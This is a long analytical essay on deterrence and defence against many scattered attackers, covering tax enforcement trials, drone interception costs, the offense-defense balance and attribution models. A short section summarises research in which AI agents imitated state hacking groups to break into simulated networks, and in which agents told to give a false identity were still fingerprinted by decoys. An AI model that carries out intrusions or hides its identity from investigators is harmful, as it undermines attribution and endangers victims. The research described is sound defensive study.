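A large field trial in Peru tested concentrated enforcement on unpaid taxes, not violence. In *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024) worked with Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima, on the cases of 13,432 taxpayers who had missed a payment. The district could garnish, or take money from, the bank accounts of about 400 people a month. The paper's model includes people who cannot pay. Each of them uses up enforcement capacity, so priority enforcement works down the ranking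 only until such people have exhausted that capacity.

The researchers randomly assigned half the taxpayers to the district's usual procedure. Officials notified all of them of their debts at once, sent legal writs to most and later garnished some accounts, favouring large debts. For the other half, officials ranked debtors by the expected return on enforcement. The top 400 had an average of six weeks to pay before garnishment, the next 400 had twelve weeks, and the rest received no specific threat. As people paid, others moved up the ranking.

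Over five months, the district collected 9.2% more from the group under priority enforcement than from the group under the usual procedure, or 7.5% more after correcting for the influence of a few large payments. The number of garnishments was nearly the same, at 533 under priority enforcement and 531 under the usual procedure, but officials sent the priority group only about a third as many writs and other notices.

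This is good evidence that concentration makes better use of a fixed capacity, but the trial did not show a population tipping from general defiance to general compliance. Jesús María usually collected most of its taxes anyway. Some debtors took weeks to respond even when paying at once was in their interest, so the researchers found it useful to threaten about twice as many people as the district could garnish. Writs, which the district enforced only weakly, increased payment about as much as a place in the top group, so debtors apparently did not calculate the odds very exactly. The district also knew each debtor's name and debt from the start, while defenders against hidden attackers usually lack such information.

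The evidence from crime is more mixed. Hahn, who favours the approach, reports that youth homicide fell by 63% after Boston's Operation Ceasefire, in which officials warned known gang members that violence would bring an immediate response. Violent crime fell by 57% in the area covered by a similar programme against drug dealers in High Point, North Carolina. Neither city assigned people to its programme at random, so other causes may explain part of the declines. Hawaii's HOPE programme gave probationers frequent drug tests and a short, prompt penalty for each failure, and most complied or failed only once. A later randomised trial of the model at four sites in other states found no overall reduction in rearrests.

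A priority list can rank attacks instead of people. According to Kapon and colleagues, Operation Ceasefire gave priority to killings in the order they occurred, which made every gang reluctant to kill first. A government facing anonymous attackers could promise to put its whole capacity into responding to the first attack on a hospital each month. It would still have to find the attackers afterwards, and its deterrence of other attacks would be weaker.

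### Cheaper investigation

Enforcement capacity could also become cheap. Becker expected technologies such as fingerprinting, wiretapping and "computer control" to lower the cost of enforcement. Artificial intelligence could reduce it much further by searching records, tracing payments and preparing case files at a small fraction of the present cost. If the number of attackers grows tenfold and investigation becomes ten times more productive, the defender may be no worse off.

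Expanding one stage of punishment leads to more punishments only if every later stage expands as well. Nagin notes that the chance of punishment is the product of a series of probabilities, including the chance of arrest and the chance of conviction after arrest. The stage that can handle the fewest cases limits the total. Jesús María could issue nearly 6,000 writs a month but only 400 garnishments, which required lawyers and banks. Software that wrote ten times as many writs would not have increased the number of garnishments. Likewise, if the courts can try only 100 attackers a month, identifying 1,000 does not add convictions.

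The prospect of being exposed may deter people even without a conviction. Nagin attributes part of the effect of certainty to the "fear of arrest", meaning the fear of losing reputation, friends and work after an arrest. Suppose an attacker who is exposed loses 50, whether or not a trial follows, and the police can expose 1,000 people a month. If there are 1,000 attackers, each is certain to be exposed, and this loss alone outweighs the gain of 40. If there are 10,000, each has a one in ten chance of being exposed, which adds only 5 to the expected penalty of 2 from the courts, so all of them continue to attack.

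AI may help more where the same people attack repeatedly. Punishing one person for a hundred attacks takes much less capacity than punishing a hundred people for one attack each, and software might be good at recognising that the same person is behind many attacks. Taking down a service that many criminals share can save capacity in a similar way. But attackers can also use AI to make themselves harder to trace, and faster investigation may produce more mistakes, which make it less credible that people who don't attack will go unpunished.

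The timing of an increase in punishment capacity also matters, because a new attack tool can spread in days while courts take years to expand. With 10,000 potential attackers, raising capacity from 100 punishments a month to 200 before a wave begins moves the tipping point from 500 attacks to 1,000. If the same increase comes after everyone has started attacking, each person's chance of punishment rises only from 1% to 2%, which is still too low to give anyone a reason to stop.

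## How the cost of denial grows with the number of attackers

Punishing ten times as many attackers takes roughly ten times as much work. The same is true of some kinds of denial, but others take no more work against ten thousand attackers than against ten.

### Three cost structures

One organisation makes a shared defence once, and everyone can then use it. When a software company fixes a flaw, writing the patch costs the same however many criminals hoped to exploit the flaw. A per-target defence, such as a guard or an air filter, protects only one place, so its total cost grows with the number of places. A per-attack defence uses up resources with each attack, so a warship that faces twice as many missiles has to fire about twice as many interceptors.

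If the shared cost is S, protecting each of M places costs t, and responding to each of N attempts costs a, the defender pays

S + tM + aN

More attackers directly increase only the last term. They can also increase M, since people with varied motives are likely to choose more varied targets. *The Geography of Coercion*, a study of Russian air strikes on Ukraine by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that cheap drones can be useful even when they miss, because they make defence more expensive and widen the area that the defender has to protect.

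Many defences combine these costs. Writing a patch is a shared cost, but somebody still has to install it on every computer. A supplier that screens orders pays for each order it checks, so its costs depend mainly on how many honest customers it has.

### Drones and interceptors

The recent wars in Ukraine and Iran show how much it costs to defend against each attack. These are wars between states, so they are a poor guide to what would deter scattered individuals. But an interceptor costs the same whether the drones come from one government or a thousand individuals.

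A Patriot interceptor missile costs over $3 million, according to the defence news site C4ISRNET (2026), while Russia can build a Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone, for as little as $35,000. When Ukraine fires a Patriot at a Shahed, it spends about 85 times what Russia spent. This ratio leaves out the value of what the drone would have destroyed. Spending $3 million to save a $100 million power station makes sense on any one night, but Russia can afford to send drones every night.

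Supply can be a tighter limit than money. During 39 days of war with Iran in early 2026, US forces used between 1,060 and 1,430 of their 2,330 most advanced Patriot interceptors, according to CSIS estimates in Small Wars Journal's *Part 3* (2026). A replacement takes about three and a half years to arrive. Just Security reports that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, made only about 600 in 2025, so the war used up roughly two years' output. After fighting resumed, stocks fell below 1,000, and Park warned in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that the shortage might force the United States and its partners to take more risks when deciding what to intercept. A large enough attack can overwhelm this kind of defence, as a crime wave can overwhelm the police. If a defender fires two interceptors at each missile, 1,000 interceptors are enough for only 500 missiles.

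Ukraine has made defence against each attack much cheaper by using small drones to hunt larger ones. C4ISRNET reports that these interceptors cost $3,000 to $5,000 each, and that in February 2026 they flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, or about one for every four sorties. Even if every sortie used up a $5,000 interceptor, destroying a drone would have cost about $21,000. That is less than the price of a Shahed, although some of the drones destroyed were probably cheaper models.

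The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* gives a monthly total for late 2026. If no interceptor missed, shooting down 4,800 drones would cost nearly $19 billion with Patriots at $3.9 million each, but about $100 million with interceptors at $21,000 each. The cost still doubles whenever the number of drones doubles, and the attacker can increase that number cheaply with decoys. Decoys made of foam and plywood make up about a third of Russia's mass attacks, according to C4ISRNET, and a defender who cannot tell them apart from armed drones has to use interceptors on both.

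Ukraine's cheap interceptors had made Russia's older, propeller-driven drones ineffective, so Russia fielded jet-powered ones that fly much faster but cost several times as much, according to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026). *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) counts about 350 jet-drone launches in June and 1,500 in July. Intercepting one can cost from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on what the defender has available, according to *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026). Ukraine has partly caught up. In one week in late November, it shot down 77% of the jet drones, all but 255, and neutralised 91% of other drones, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026).

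### The mathematics of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A defence that stops 999 attempts in every 1,000 has p = 0.001. It protects well against a few attempts but very badly against many.

| Number of attempts, N | Chance of at least one success at p = 0.001 | Success rate that would hold this chance at 10% |
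|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 10% | 1 in 950 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 9,500 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 1 in 95,000 |

When the success rate per attempt, p, is small, the risk depends almost entirely on Np, the average number of successes in N attempts. To keep the risk constant as N grows, p must fall in proportion to 1/N. With ten times as many attempts, the success rate must be one-tenth as high.

Defending against many more attackers may be less expensive than it sounds. If every layer of a defence independently stops 90% of the attempts that reach it, one extra layer offsets a tenfold increase in attempts, and three offset a thousandfold increase. The number of layers needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. But layers often share a weakness. Someone with a stolen administrator's password may get past several of them at once, and adding another layer that accepts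 the same password won't stop them.

The chance of at least one success matters most when a single success would be a catastrophe. For lesser attacks, the defender cares more about how many succeed, and many can get through even when the interception rate is high. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* reports that the American-led coalition intercepted up to 90% of the missiles and drones that Iran fired at US bases. The rest did an estimated $4.0 billion to $9.4 billion of damage, because Iran fired thousands. More launches can also cancel an improvement in defence. The think tank CEPA reports that the share of Russian drones reaching their targets fell from almost 19% in some months of autumn 2025 to 8% in March 2026. At the lower rate, Russia would have to launch about 2.4 times as many drones for the same number to get through.

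The formula's weak point is that it assumes attempts are independent. Attackers learn from their own failures and from one another, which raises p over time. A large attack may also exhaust the defence, so that later attempts are more likely to succeed. But thousands of people may try the same trick and fail for the same reason, so that the thousandth attempt adds almost no risk. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found hit rates as low as 5% in some very large or deep attacks and between 40% and 50% in attacks of 100 to 200 drones a day, and no single value of p fits both. The difference may be due as much to the distance the drones flew as to their number.

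### Stopping a whole class of attack

Shared defences are valuable because they can make many attempts fail together. Once a patch removes a flaw, p is zero on every patched computer for any attack that needs the flaw, so the formula gives a risk of zero from these attacks for any N. Formal verification is meant to achieve the same result by proving mathematically that a program lacks certain kinds of flaw.

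A flaw in a shared defence exposes everyone who relies on it. Suppose 1,000 companies build separate systems, each with a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw. On average ten of them are vulnerable, and at least one almost certainly is. If they all use one system with the same 1% chance of a flaw, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no company is vulnerable and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. The shared system is clearly better if society can cope with all 1,000 being vulnerable at once, but it may be worse if 1,000 simultaneous failures would do far more than 1,000 times the damage of one.

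*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) examines this problem for AI agents, which take actions as well as making predictions. It shows that if many agents use the same underlying model, adding more agents does not dilute the risk from a flaw in that model. The attacker's prize may grow with each new user while the cost of finding the flaw stays the same. In the decision rule, a popular defence raises B for anyone who can break it. The paper's models use illustrative numbers, so they show how the danger arises but not how large it is.

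The number of attackers therefore still matters, because more people may look for the flaw. If each of 1,000 attackers has a one in a thousand chance of finding it, the chance that somebody does is again 63%, and that person can sell it to the rest. A shared defence withstands any number of attackers only if it has no such flaw or the defenders find the flaw first.

### When both sides search harder

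In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model software flaws and ground invasions. In these models, as attackers and defenders both invest more, the added investment first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

Their model of software flaws assumes a program with V vulnerabilities. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds D and fixes them. The attacker can use only the ones that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

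A × (V − D) / V

With ten vulnerabilities and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

| Vulnerabilities that each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort by both gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Later the defender has fixed most of the flaws that can be found. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a similar pattern in land warfare, where a defender with few troops leaves gaps and one with enough troops can cover the whole front. They suggest that France might have done notably better in 1940 if both sides had spent twice as much, because cost was probably one reason the Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border.

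The pattern appears when an attacker needs a gap to succeed, full coverage of any one point stops an attack there, and the defender can eventually cover every point but leaves gaps until then. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets these conditions. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a defender cannot fill the sky with them because they would get in one another's way.

In a simple model, the defender divides D interceptors evenly among A missiles. If each interceptor works with probability P and every missile that survives hits its target, the average number of hits is A(1 − P)^(D/A). With P = 0.5, 100 missiles and 300 interceptors, an average of 12.5 missiles get through. Doubling both the missiles and the interceptors doubles the hits to 25. To keep the average at 12.5 against 200 missiles, the defender needs 800 interceptors, so twice as many missiles require more than two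 and a half times as many interceptors.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones may eventually do better, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, but they call this "far from certain". Ukraine's interceptors have so far made it cheaper to stop each attack, but some attacks still get through.

The software model has only one attacker, but it is easy to extend to many. Suppose the defender has fixed eight of the ten vulnerabilities and each attacker finds one of the ten at random. A lone attacker has a 20% chance of finding something usable. Ten attackers working separately will find, on average, 1.3 of the two remaining flaws, and a hundred will almost certainly find both. If the defender has fixed all ten, even a million attackers will find nothing usable. Additional attackers therefore make the defense less effective only when some vulnerabilities remain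 unfixed.

Real programs are harder to clear of flaws, because each update can introduce new ones. Automated tools for finding vulnerabilities increase both sides' search effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect them, other things being equal, to help attackers at first and defenders later, once defenders can find most flaws faster than developers introduce new ones. This shift would come sooner if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) reviews nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concludes that there is no single answer to how AI will affect them all. The models are more useful for identifying what to measure, such as how much the two sides' discoveries overlap and how quickly new flaws appear, than for predicting which side will benefit.

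### Paying for the weakest link

A patch protects only those who install it. When an intruder can spread from one organisation to others, the safety of all of them depends partly on the least protected one, which may have little reason to spend more on security.

Suppose ten firms share a network, and a breach anywhere costs each of them 100. Attackers have a 50% chance of getting in through any unprotected firm, and a firm can close its own entrance for 30. If the other nine firms are protected, the tenth can reduce the risk of a breach from 50% to zero. That is worth 50 to it, so it buys the protection. If one of the other nine is unprotected, the risk falls only from 75% to 50%, which is worth 25, so the firm doesn't buy it. If none of the other nine is protected, the benefit is about 0.1. It is therefore stable for every firm to protect itself, and also for none to. Similarly, when police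 have limited capacity, it is stable for everyone to refrain from attacking, and also for everyone to attack.

Now suppose one of the firms is small and would lose only 40 in a breach. Even when all the others have protected themselves, closing its entrance would save it only 20 on average, less than the 30 it would cost, so it leaves the entrance open. This costs the other nine firms an average of 50 each, or 450 in total. Lohn notes that small organisations cannot afford large security teams or the most talented defenders but can still carry substantial risk. The larger firms could pay for the small one's protection and save far more than they spent, though each would prefer that another did it.

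Nagaraj and Lee derive a more general version of this result. When harm spreads between organisations, each invests too little in prevention, and the shortfall is proportional to how far a breach would spread. They see this as an argument for regulation. The problem gets worse as attackers multiply, because thousands of intruders are likely to find a neglected entrance that one might overlook. A shared defence is easier to finance because it needs only one funder, but everyone who would benefit still has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay.

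### When trying costs nothing

Under the decision rule, denial deters only if it pushes p below

(C + qF) / B

With no chance of punishment, this threshold is C/B. For an attacker who values success at 100, it is 10% when trying costs 10 and 0.01% when trying costs 0.01. If trying is free, any chance of success above zero makes an attack worthwhile, so denial can defeat nearly every attack and still not deter anyone from trying.

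Russia's drone campaign shows how much failure an attacker may accept when attempts are cheap. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* found that about 90% of Shahed drones failed to reach their targets up to the end of 2024. At $35,000 per drone, each target struck cost about $350,000. This is C/p, the value of a target at which an attack breaks even. Russia's next cheapest long-range option, a cruise missile, cost about $1 million per target struck, so the drones would have kept their advantage unless their success rate fell below 3.5%. Despite these failures, Russia launched more drones in the last four months of 2024 than in the previous 23 months combined.

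Better defence later made Russia's attacks more expensive by pushing it towards jet drones, but Russia did not stop. In September 2026, Ukraine's interception rate for jet drones reached 55%, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on such drones and similar weapons in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). A defence that stopped 96.5% of attempts would raise the break-even value of a target to $1 million if each attempt cost $35,000, but to only $10 if each attempt were an automated message costing 35 cents.

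Free attempts are probably rare, because even an automated attack takes somebody's time, and a failed one may reveal a technique that the defender can then block. Attackers with limited time may also move to an easier target, which displaces the attack rather than preventing it. The defender can deter even free attempts by closing off a class of attack completely, so that p is zero, or by making success worthless, so that B is zero, provided that attackers believe the defender has done so.

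A small risk of punishment also helps, because the expected penalty makes the right side of the rule greater than zero again. If each attempt carries a one in a thousand chance of a penalty of 200, the expected penalty is 0.2, and a success rate below 0.2% deters an attacker who values success at 100. Repeated attempts can also increase an attacker's risk, since somebody who makes 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of getting caught at least once. But if 1,000 people make one attempt each, each of them faces only a 0.1% chance, even though the defender faces the same number of attempts.

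### Comparing the cost of denial and punishment

We can compare the costs of the two strategies using invented prices. Suppose each attacker makes one attempt a month. To stop an established wave of attacks, the police need to be able to punish more than a fifth of the attackers each month, as in the earlier example, at $10,000 per punishment. A per-attack defence costs $1,000 per attempt. A per-target defence protects 1,000 places at $5,000 a month for each layer, and needs one more layer whenever the number of attackers grows tenfold. A shared defence costs $10 million a month to maintain.

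| Attackers | Punishment | Per-attack defence | Per-target defence | Shared defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2 million | $1 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| 10,000 | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 100,000 | $200 million | $100 million | $15 million | $10 million |

The shared defence is the most expensive option against 1,000 attackers and the cheapest against 100,000. Different prices would change the number of attackers at which it becomes cheaper than punishment, here 5,000, but not the shapes of the curves. The table favours per-attack defence. If the same share of attempts gets through, ten times as many attempts mean ten times as many successes, and in the missile model, preventing that increase takes more than ten times as many interceptors. The table also favours per-target defence by assuming that each new layer works independently of the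 others.

Punishment can cost much less than the table shows if deterrence has not yet broken down. Its cost stays flat while attacks remain below the tipping point, then jumps to the level in the table. A per-attack defence has a similar advantage if potential attackers believe it works and attempts are expensive, because the defender spends nothing on stopping attacks that nobody attempts. That advantage disappears as the cost of an attempt falls to zero.

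Governments rarely know how many attackers they will face. A government that plans for 1,000 attackers and faces 100,000 would need a hundred times its punishment budget to regain control. Its shared defence would cost the same and would still work, unless one of the extra 99,000 attackers found a flaw in it.

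## Punishment when the attacker is hidden or out of reach

The cost of $10,000 per punishment in the last comparison applies only if the police can find the attacker, convince a court and make an arrest. More generally, a defender has to know who attacked, prove it to the people whose support the punishment requires, and reach the attacker. A hidden attacker may escape punishment at any of these steps.

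These chances multiply. If a defender identifies half of all attackers, can prove half of those cases and can reach 40% of the people in them, it will punish 10% of attackers, which is the starting value of q in the first example. Identifying every attacker would double q to 20%. If every attacker is out of reach, q is zero however well the defender identifies attackers and proves cases.

### Knowing, proving and reaching

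Attribution gets harder as the number of suspects grows, even if the evidence is just as good. Suppose a clue, such as a coding habit, always fits the guilty person and also one innocent person in 1,000. If investigators check one of ten equally likely suspects and the clue fits, the probability that this person is guilty is about 99%. If there are 10,000 equally likely suspects, the clue will also fit about ten innocent people, and the probability that any one person it fits is guilty falls to about 9%.

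Clues to an attacker's identity also become less distinctive when many attackers use the same tools. *The Lawful Losers?* (Eisenmann, 2025), an article on why democracies struggle to deter cyberattacks, describes the spread of prepackaged hacking software. A thousand customers of the same product are likely to leave similar traces.

Some attackers plant misleading clues, which is known as a false-flag operation. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, cite the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence carried it out using North Korean internet addresses. Investigators can also misidentify attackers who plant no false clues. In 1998, three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into American military computers. The Pentagon initially blamed Iraq, and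 the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

A government that knows who attacked may still be unable to prove it. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, notes that identifying the computer behind an attack is hard, and proving who was using it or who gave the orders is harder. Eisenmann argues that this problem is worst for democracies, where due process and standards of evidence slow attribution and limit secret reprisals. Sakellariadis, in *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'*, argues that knowing who attacked is not enough, and that the longer, more demanding analysis required discourages states from relying on punishment.

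Repussard is more optimistic about the evidence in *There Is No Attribution Problem, Only a Diplomatic One*. Governments have combined technical traces with intelligence and diplomatic knowledge to name attackers with high confidence. This may be true of states, which are few and closely watched. A government can also build one case against a state for dozens of attacks, but it needs a separate case for each of a thousand unconnected individuals.

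Some attackers are out of reach even after they have been identified. Lohn points out that the criminals behind ransomware and other extortion often live in countries that protect them from their foreign victims. The host government may direct them, and some are state hackers earning money on the side. Victims' governments can pressure the host, but threatening the criminals directly has little effect. Investigators may spend weeks on a case before learning that the suspect lives in such a country.

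### Hiding behind other suspects

Baliga and colleagues use game theory to study a defender who is unsure whom to blame. In their model, at most one of several potential attackers has an opportunity to attack at a time. An attacker who takes it gains x, and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against him. The defender sees only an imperfect signal, which may miss a real attack, raise a false alarm or point to the wrong attacker.

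Retaliation is worth y to the defender if the target is guilty and y − 1 if the target is innocent. The defender therefore retaliates only against somebody whose probability of guilt is above 1 − y. If y is 0.25, the threshold is 75%. Attackers go ahead if x is greater than the amount by which attacking raises their chance of suffering retaliation. Only the increase counts, because even if they don't attack, they may suffer retaliation for a false alarm or for somebody else's attack.

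The attackers in this model do not care what happens to one another, but each affects how much the defender suspects the others. If one starts attacking more often, the defender has more reason to blame him for any given attack and less reason to blame the others. The others then run a smaller risk of punishment, so they attack more often too. When Baliga and colleagues let one attacker imitate the rest, the most attractive to imitate are those who are aggressive, easy to detect and easy to identify, because a signal that points to such an attacker is especially convincing. North Korea was useful cover for Russia in 2018 because it was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures.

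Enforcement swamping depends on a shortage of police, but this effect occurs even though the defender in the model can retaliate as often as it likes. The model also has one equilibrium instead of two, because the defender judges how suspect each attacker is relative to the others. If all of them attack twice as often, each is at least as suspect as before and no safer from retaliation.

Each suspect is safer when there are more of them. If the defender punishes only when at least 75% sure of a suspect's guilt, a clue that fits one innocent person in 1,000 is enough to justify punishment with up to about 330 equally likely suspects. With more suspects than that, the defender holds back, so any of them can attack without fearing punishment based on that clue.

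### When better detection backfires

Baliga and colleagues show that a defender who detects more attacks does not always deter more of them. In their hypothetical case, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who is guilty.

| | Before the improvement | After the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks | One third missed, two thirds look Israeli | Two thirds look Israeli, one third look Saudi |
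| Saudi attacks | One third missed, one third look Israeli, one third look Saudi | Unchanged |
| Israel attacks when it has the opportunity | 80% of the time | Always |
| Saudi Arabia attacks when it has the opportunity | 50% of the time | Always |
| Iran retaliates | After every attack it detects | Never |

At first, an attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, and one that looks Israeli is 76% likely to be Israeli, so Iran retaliates after both. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. Iran can no longer be sure who is behind attacks that look Saudi, so it stops retaliating after them, and Saudi Arabia begins to attack at every opportunity. Some of the extra Saudi attacks look Israeli, so the probability that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli drops to 62%. Iran stops retaliating after those as well, and Israel also begins to attack at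 every opportunity.

Being able to identify some attacks with certainty can lead to more attacks, even when there is only one possible attacker. Suppose American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and find it in a quarter of North Korean attacks. They will certainly retaliate when they find it. But when the code is missing, they have more reason than before to suspect a false alarm, so they are less willing to retaliate. In the paper's numerical example, North Korea attacks 25% of the time before the discovery and 33% after it.

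Other improvements always strengthen deterrence in the model, including reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks by people whom the defender can then identify correctly. The defender would even gain by failing to detect attacks that it cannot attribute confidently enough to punish, because detecting them only makes the evidence against others less clear. These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's detection is, and an improvement kept secret from them cannot harm the defender.

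A defender who can commit to a policy in advance deters more attacks, but the best policy can mean retaliating more after some signals and less after others. In one example, the chance of retaliation rises from 50% to 75% after a strong signal and falls from 50% to zero after a weaker one. The defender should direct its extra threats at the adversaries who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. Adversaries are easier to deter when their attacks are easy to attribute or when they respond strongly to threats. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an article for general readers, the same researchers accept that the United States "cannot deter or retaliate against every cyberattack".

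The model's numbers are illustrative, and the incidents that Baliga and colleagues describe are consistent with the model but don't test it. Its advice is also less reassuring when many scattered actors can attack, because a government that punishes only in clear cases may deter careless attackers but leave well-hidden ones with almost nothing to fear.

### Punishing interests instead of people

Blagden thinks strategists have exaggerated the attribution problem because they confuse an attacker's identity with its interests. Someone who uses a cyberattack to coerce a government has to reveal how they want it to change its behaviour. The government can then threaten the interests the attacker was trying to advance. For example, if Russia suffered an attack that served NATO's interests, it could retaliate against interests that all NATO members share, even if it did not know which member was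 responsible.

Blagden's main example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities and was discovered in 2010. Iran could not be certain who had made it, but the plausible culprits were the United States, Israel and their allies, all of whom cared about the security of America's partners in the Middle East. According to Blagden, Iran retaliated against several of them through cyberattacks on American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco, and through armed groups hostile to Israel.

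Attackers can disguise their aims or frame a rival. Blagden answers that a victim can rank the parties that benefit most from an attack and see whether the leading suspect sacrifices that benefit to signal its innocence. A refusal would suggest guilt. He admits that retaliation may still hit innocent states or civilians, which is morally questionable and may create new enemies.

This argument works best when only a few states share an interest. Suppose a government will impose a penalty of 200 on every supporter of a cause if any of them attacks in a given month. If there are two supporters and each expects the other to attack with a probability of 5%, attacking raises a supporter's chance of being penalized from 5% to 100%, which adds 190 to the expected penalty. With 100 supporters and the same 5% probability for each, the chance that at least one of the other 99 attacks is already over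 99%. One more attack adds about 1 to the expected penalty, so the threat deters almost nobody, and most of the people penalized have done nothing.

Many individual attackers also make no demands. Blagden excludes people who hack for enjoyment, and says the same may be true of those who do it only for money. An extortionist demands a ransom, but this reveals little except that the attacker wants money, as nearly everyone does. A victim can refuse to pay, but this is denial rather than punishment, because it lowers B, the value of success.

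Blagden is somewhat reassured that attackers of this kind are less likely than states to have the means to cause mass casualties. That was a reasonable judgement in 2020, but it depends on a gap in capability that narrows as those means spread.

### The record on large attacks

Investigators have identified terrorists more often than the attribution problem might suggest. The political scientists Lieber and Press studied past attacks to find out whether a government could secretly give terrorists a nuclear weapon. Their database covered more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?* The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the attribution rate was 40% for attacks that killed four or fewer people and 73% for those that killed more than 100. The rate was 97% for attacks that killed at least ten people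 on the territory of the United States or a major ally.

Lieber and Press argue that tracing a guilty group to its sponsor would also be easy, because few countries sponsor terrorism and few groups have several sponsors. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a summary of their work, concludes that giving terrorists a nuclear weapon would be as suicidal for a state as using it directly.

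These figures are good evidence that a state or an established group should not expect a massacre to remain anonymous. They are weaker evidence about a world with many capable individuals. The rate is probably high partly because large attacks have been rare, so governments could put enormous effort into each investigation. Another reason, which Blagden mentions in connection with cyberattacks, is that fewer suspects are capable of more severe attacks. If cheap technology lets many more people cause severe harm, there will be more capable suspects, and each investigation may get fewer resources.

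Identifying the responsible group is also easier than catching its members. With the earlier chances of proof and reach, 50% and 40%, an attribution rate of 97% gives a q of about 19%, just short of the 20% needed to deter the attacker in the first example. After a massacre, a government would surely try harder than usual to prove its case and reach the culprits. It might not after a minor attack, and an attribution rate of 40% would lower q to 8%.

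### AI and attribution

Analysts often attribute a cyberattack by comparing the intruder's methods with those of known groups. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could imitate these methods. They instructed agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, to behave like five well-known Russian, Chinese and North Korean groups and attack two simulated networks defended by other AI agents. The attackers broke into the company network in all ten trials, but had no clear success in ten trials on a better-partitioned military network.

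On the company network, 55% to 80% of the techniques the agents used appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. All five began by scanning the network and guessing passwords, and differed only later. An analyst who caught such an intruder early would have little evidence to tell the groups apart.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that individuals can now pass for state hackers, which undermines attribution based on methods, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. Different groups share many techniques, so a partial match with one group's profile would not necessarily fool an analyst. The agents also did not write custom malware, encrypt their communications with the machines they controlled or cover their tracks, as some of the real groups do. The lead researchers work for a security company and used its software for the attacks. Still, if false flags become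 easy, even genuine evidence against a state becomes less convincing, and by the logic of Baliga and colleagues' model, the state may then attack more often.

AI agents also leave traces of their own. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that offer an intruder something valuable, such as login credentials, but first make it do something that reveals something about it. One decoy might require a written explanation of a software change, because AI models differ in their wording and in the details they include. Others test the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands, for example by delaying a response to see how long the harness waits before giving up.

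Using the decoys, the researchers identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, and the right harness out of four 92% of the time. When they told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still helped identify them. *AgentTrace* (2026) reports over 94% accuracy even for agents instructed to deny their identity. But Pasquini and colleagues point out that this method requires the investigator to give the agent instructions, which the victim of an attack normally cannot do.

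AI can also help analysts interpret evidence. In *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, Adamov and Carlsson (2025) used ChatGPT and older machine-learning methods to analyse a Russian cyberattack on Ukrainian government bodies in January 2022. The evidence overlapped with the methods of one Russian military intelligence unit but pointed strongly to another, especially when the researchers gave ChatGPT additional intelligence. However, they tested only this one attack, which investigators had already attributed. Balassone and colleagues cite other research in which language models made inconsistent and overconfident attributions, particularly when they had little data. Confusing two units of the same service matters little to a government that wants to punish Russia, but a government that confuses two private individuals would punish an innocent person.

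Identifying the software behind an attack can also leave many possible attackers. If 10,000 suspects were spread evenly across every combination of 15 models and four harnesses, knowing both for certain would shorten the list to about 167 people. The list would shrink much less if the attacker used the same combination as most of the other suspects. An AI company's account records might then connect one customer to the attack, but not if the attacker ran a freely available model on their own computer.

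## Attackers who do not fear punishment

Even a government that could identify and reach every attacker would not deter all of them. Some attackers are undeterrable, meaning that no punishment the defender can credibly threaten would stop them. They are undeterrable for very different reasons, and those reasons affect what else might stop them.

### Why threats fail

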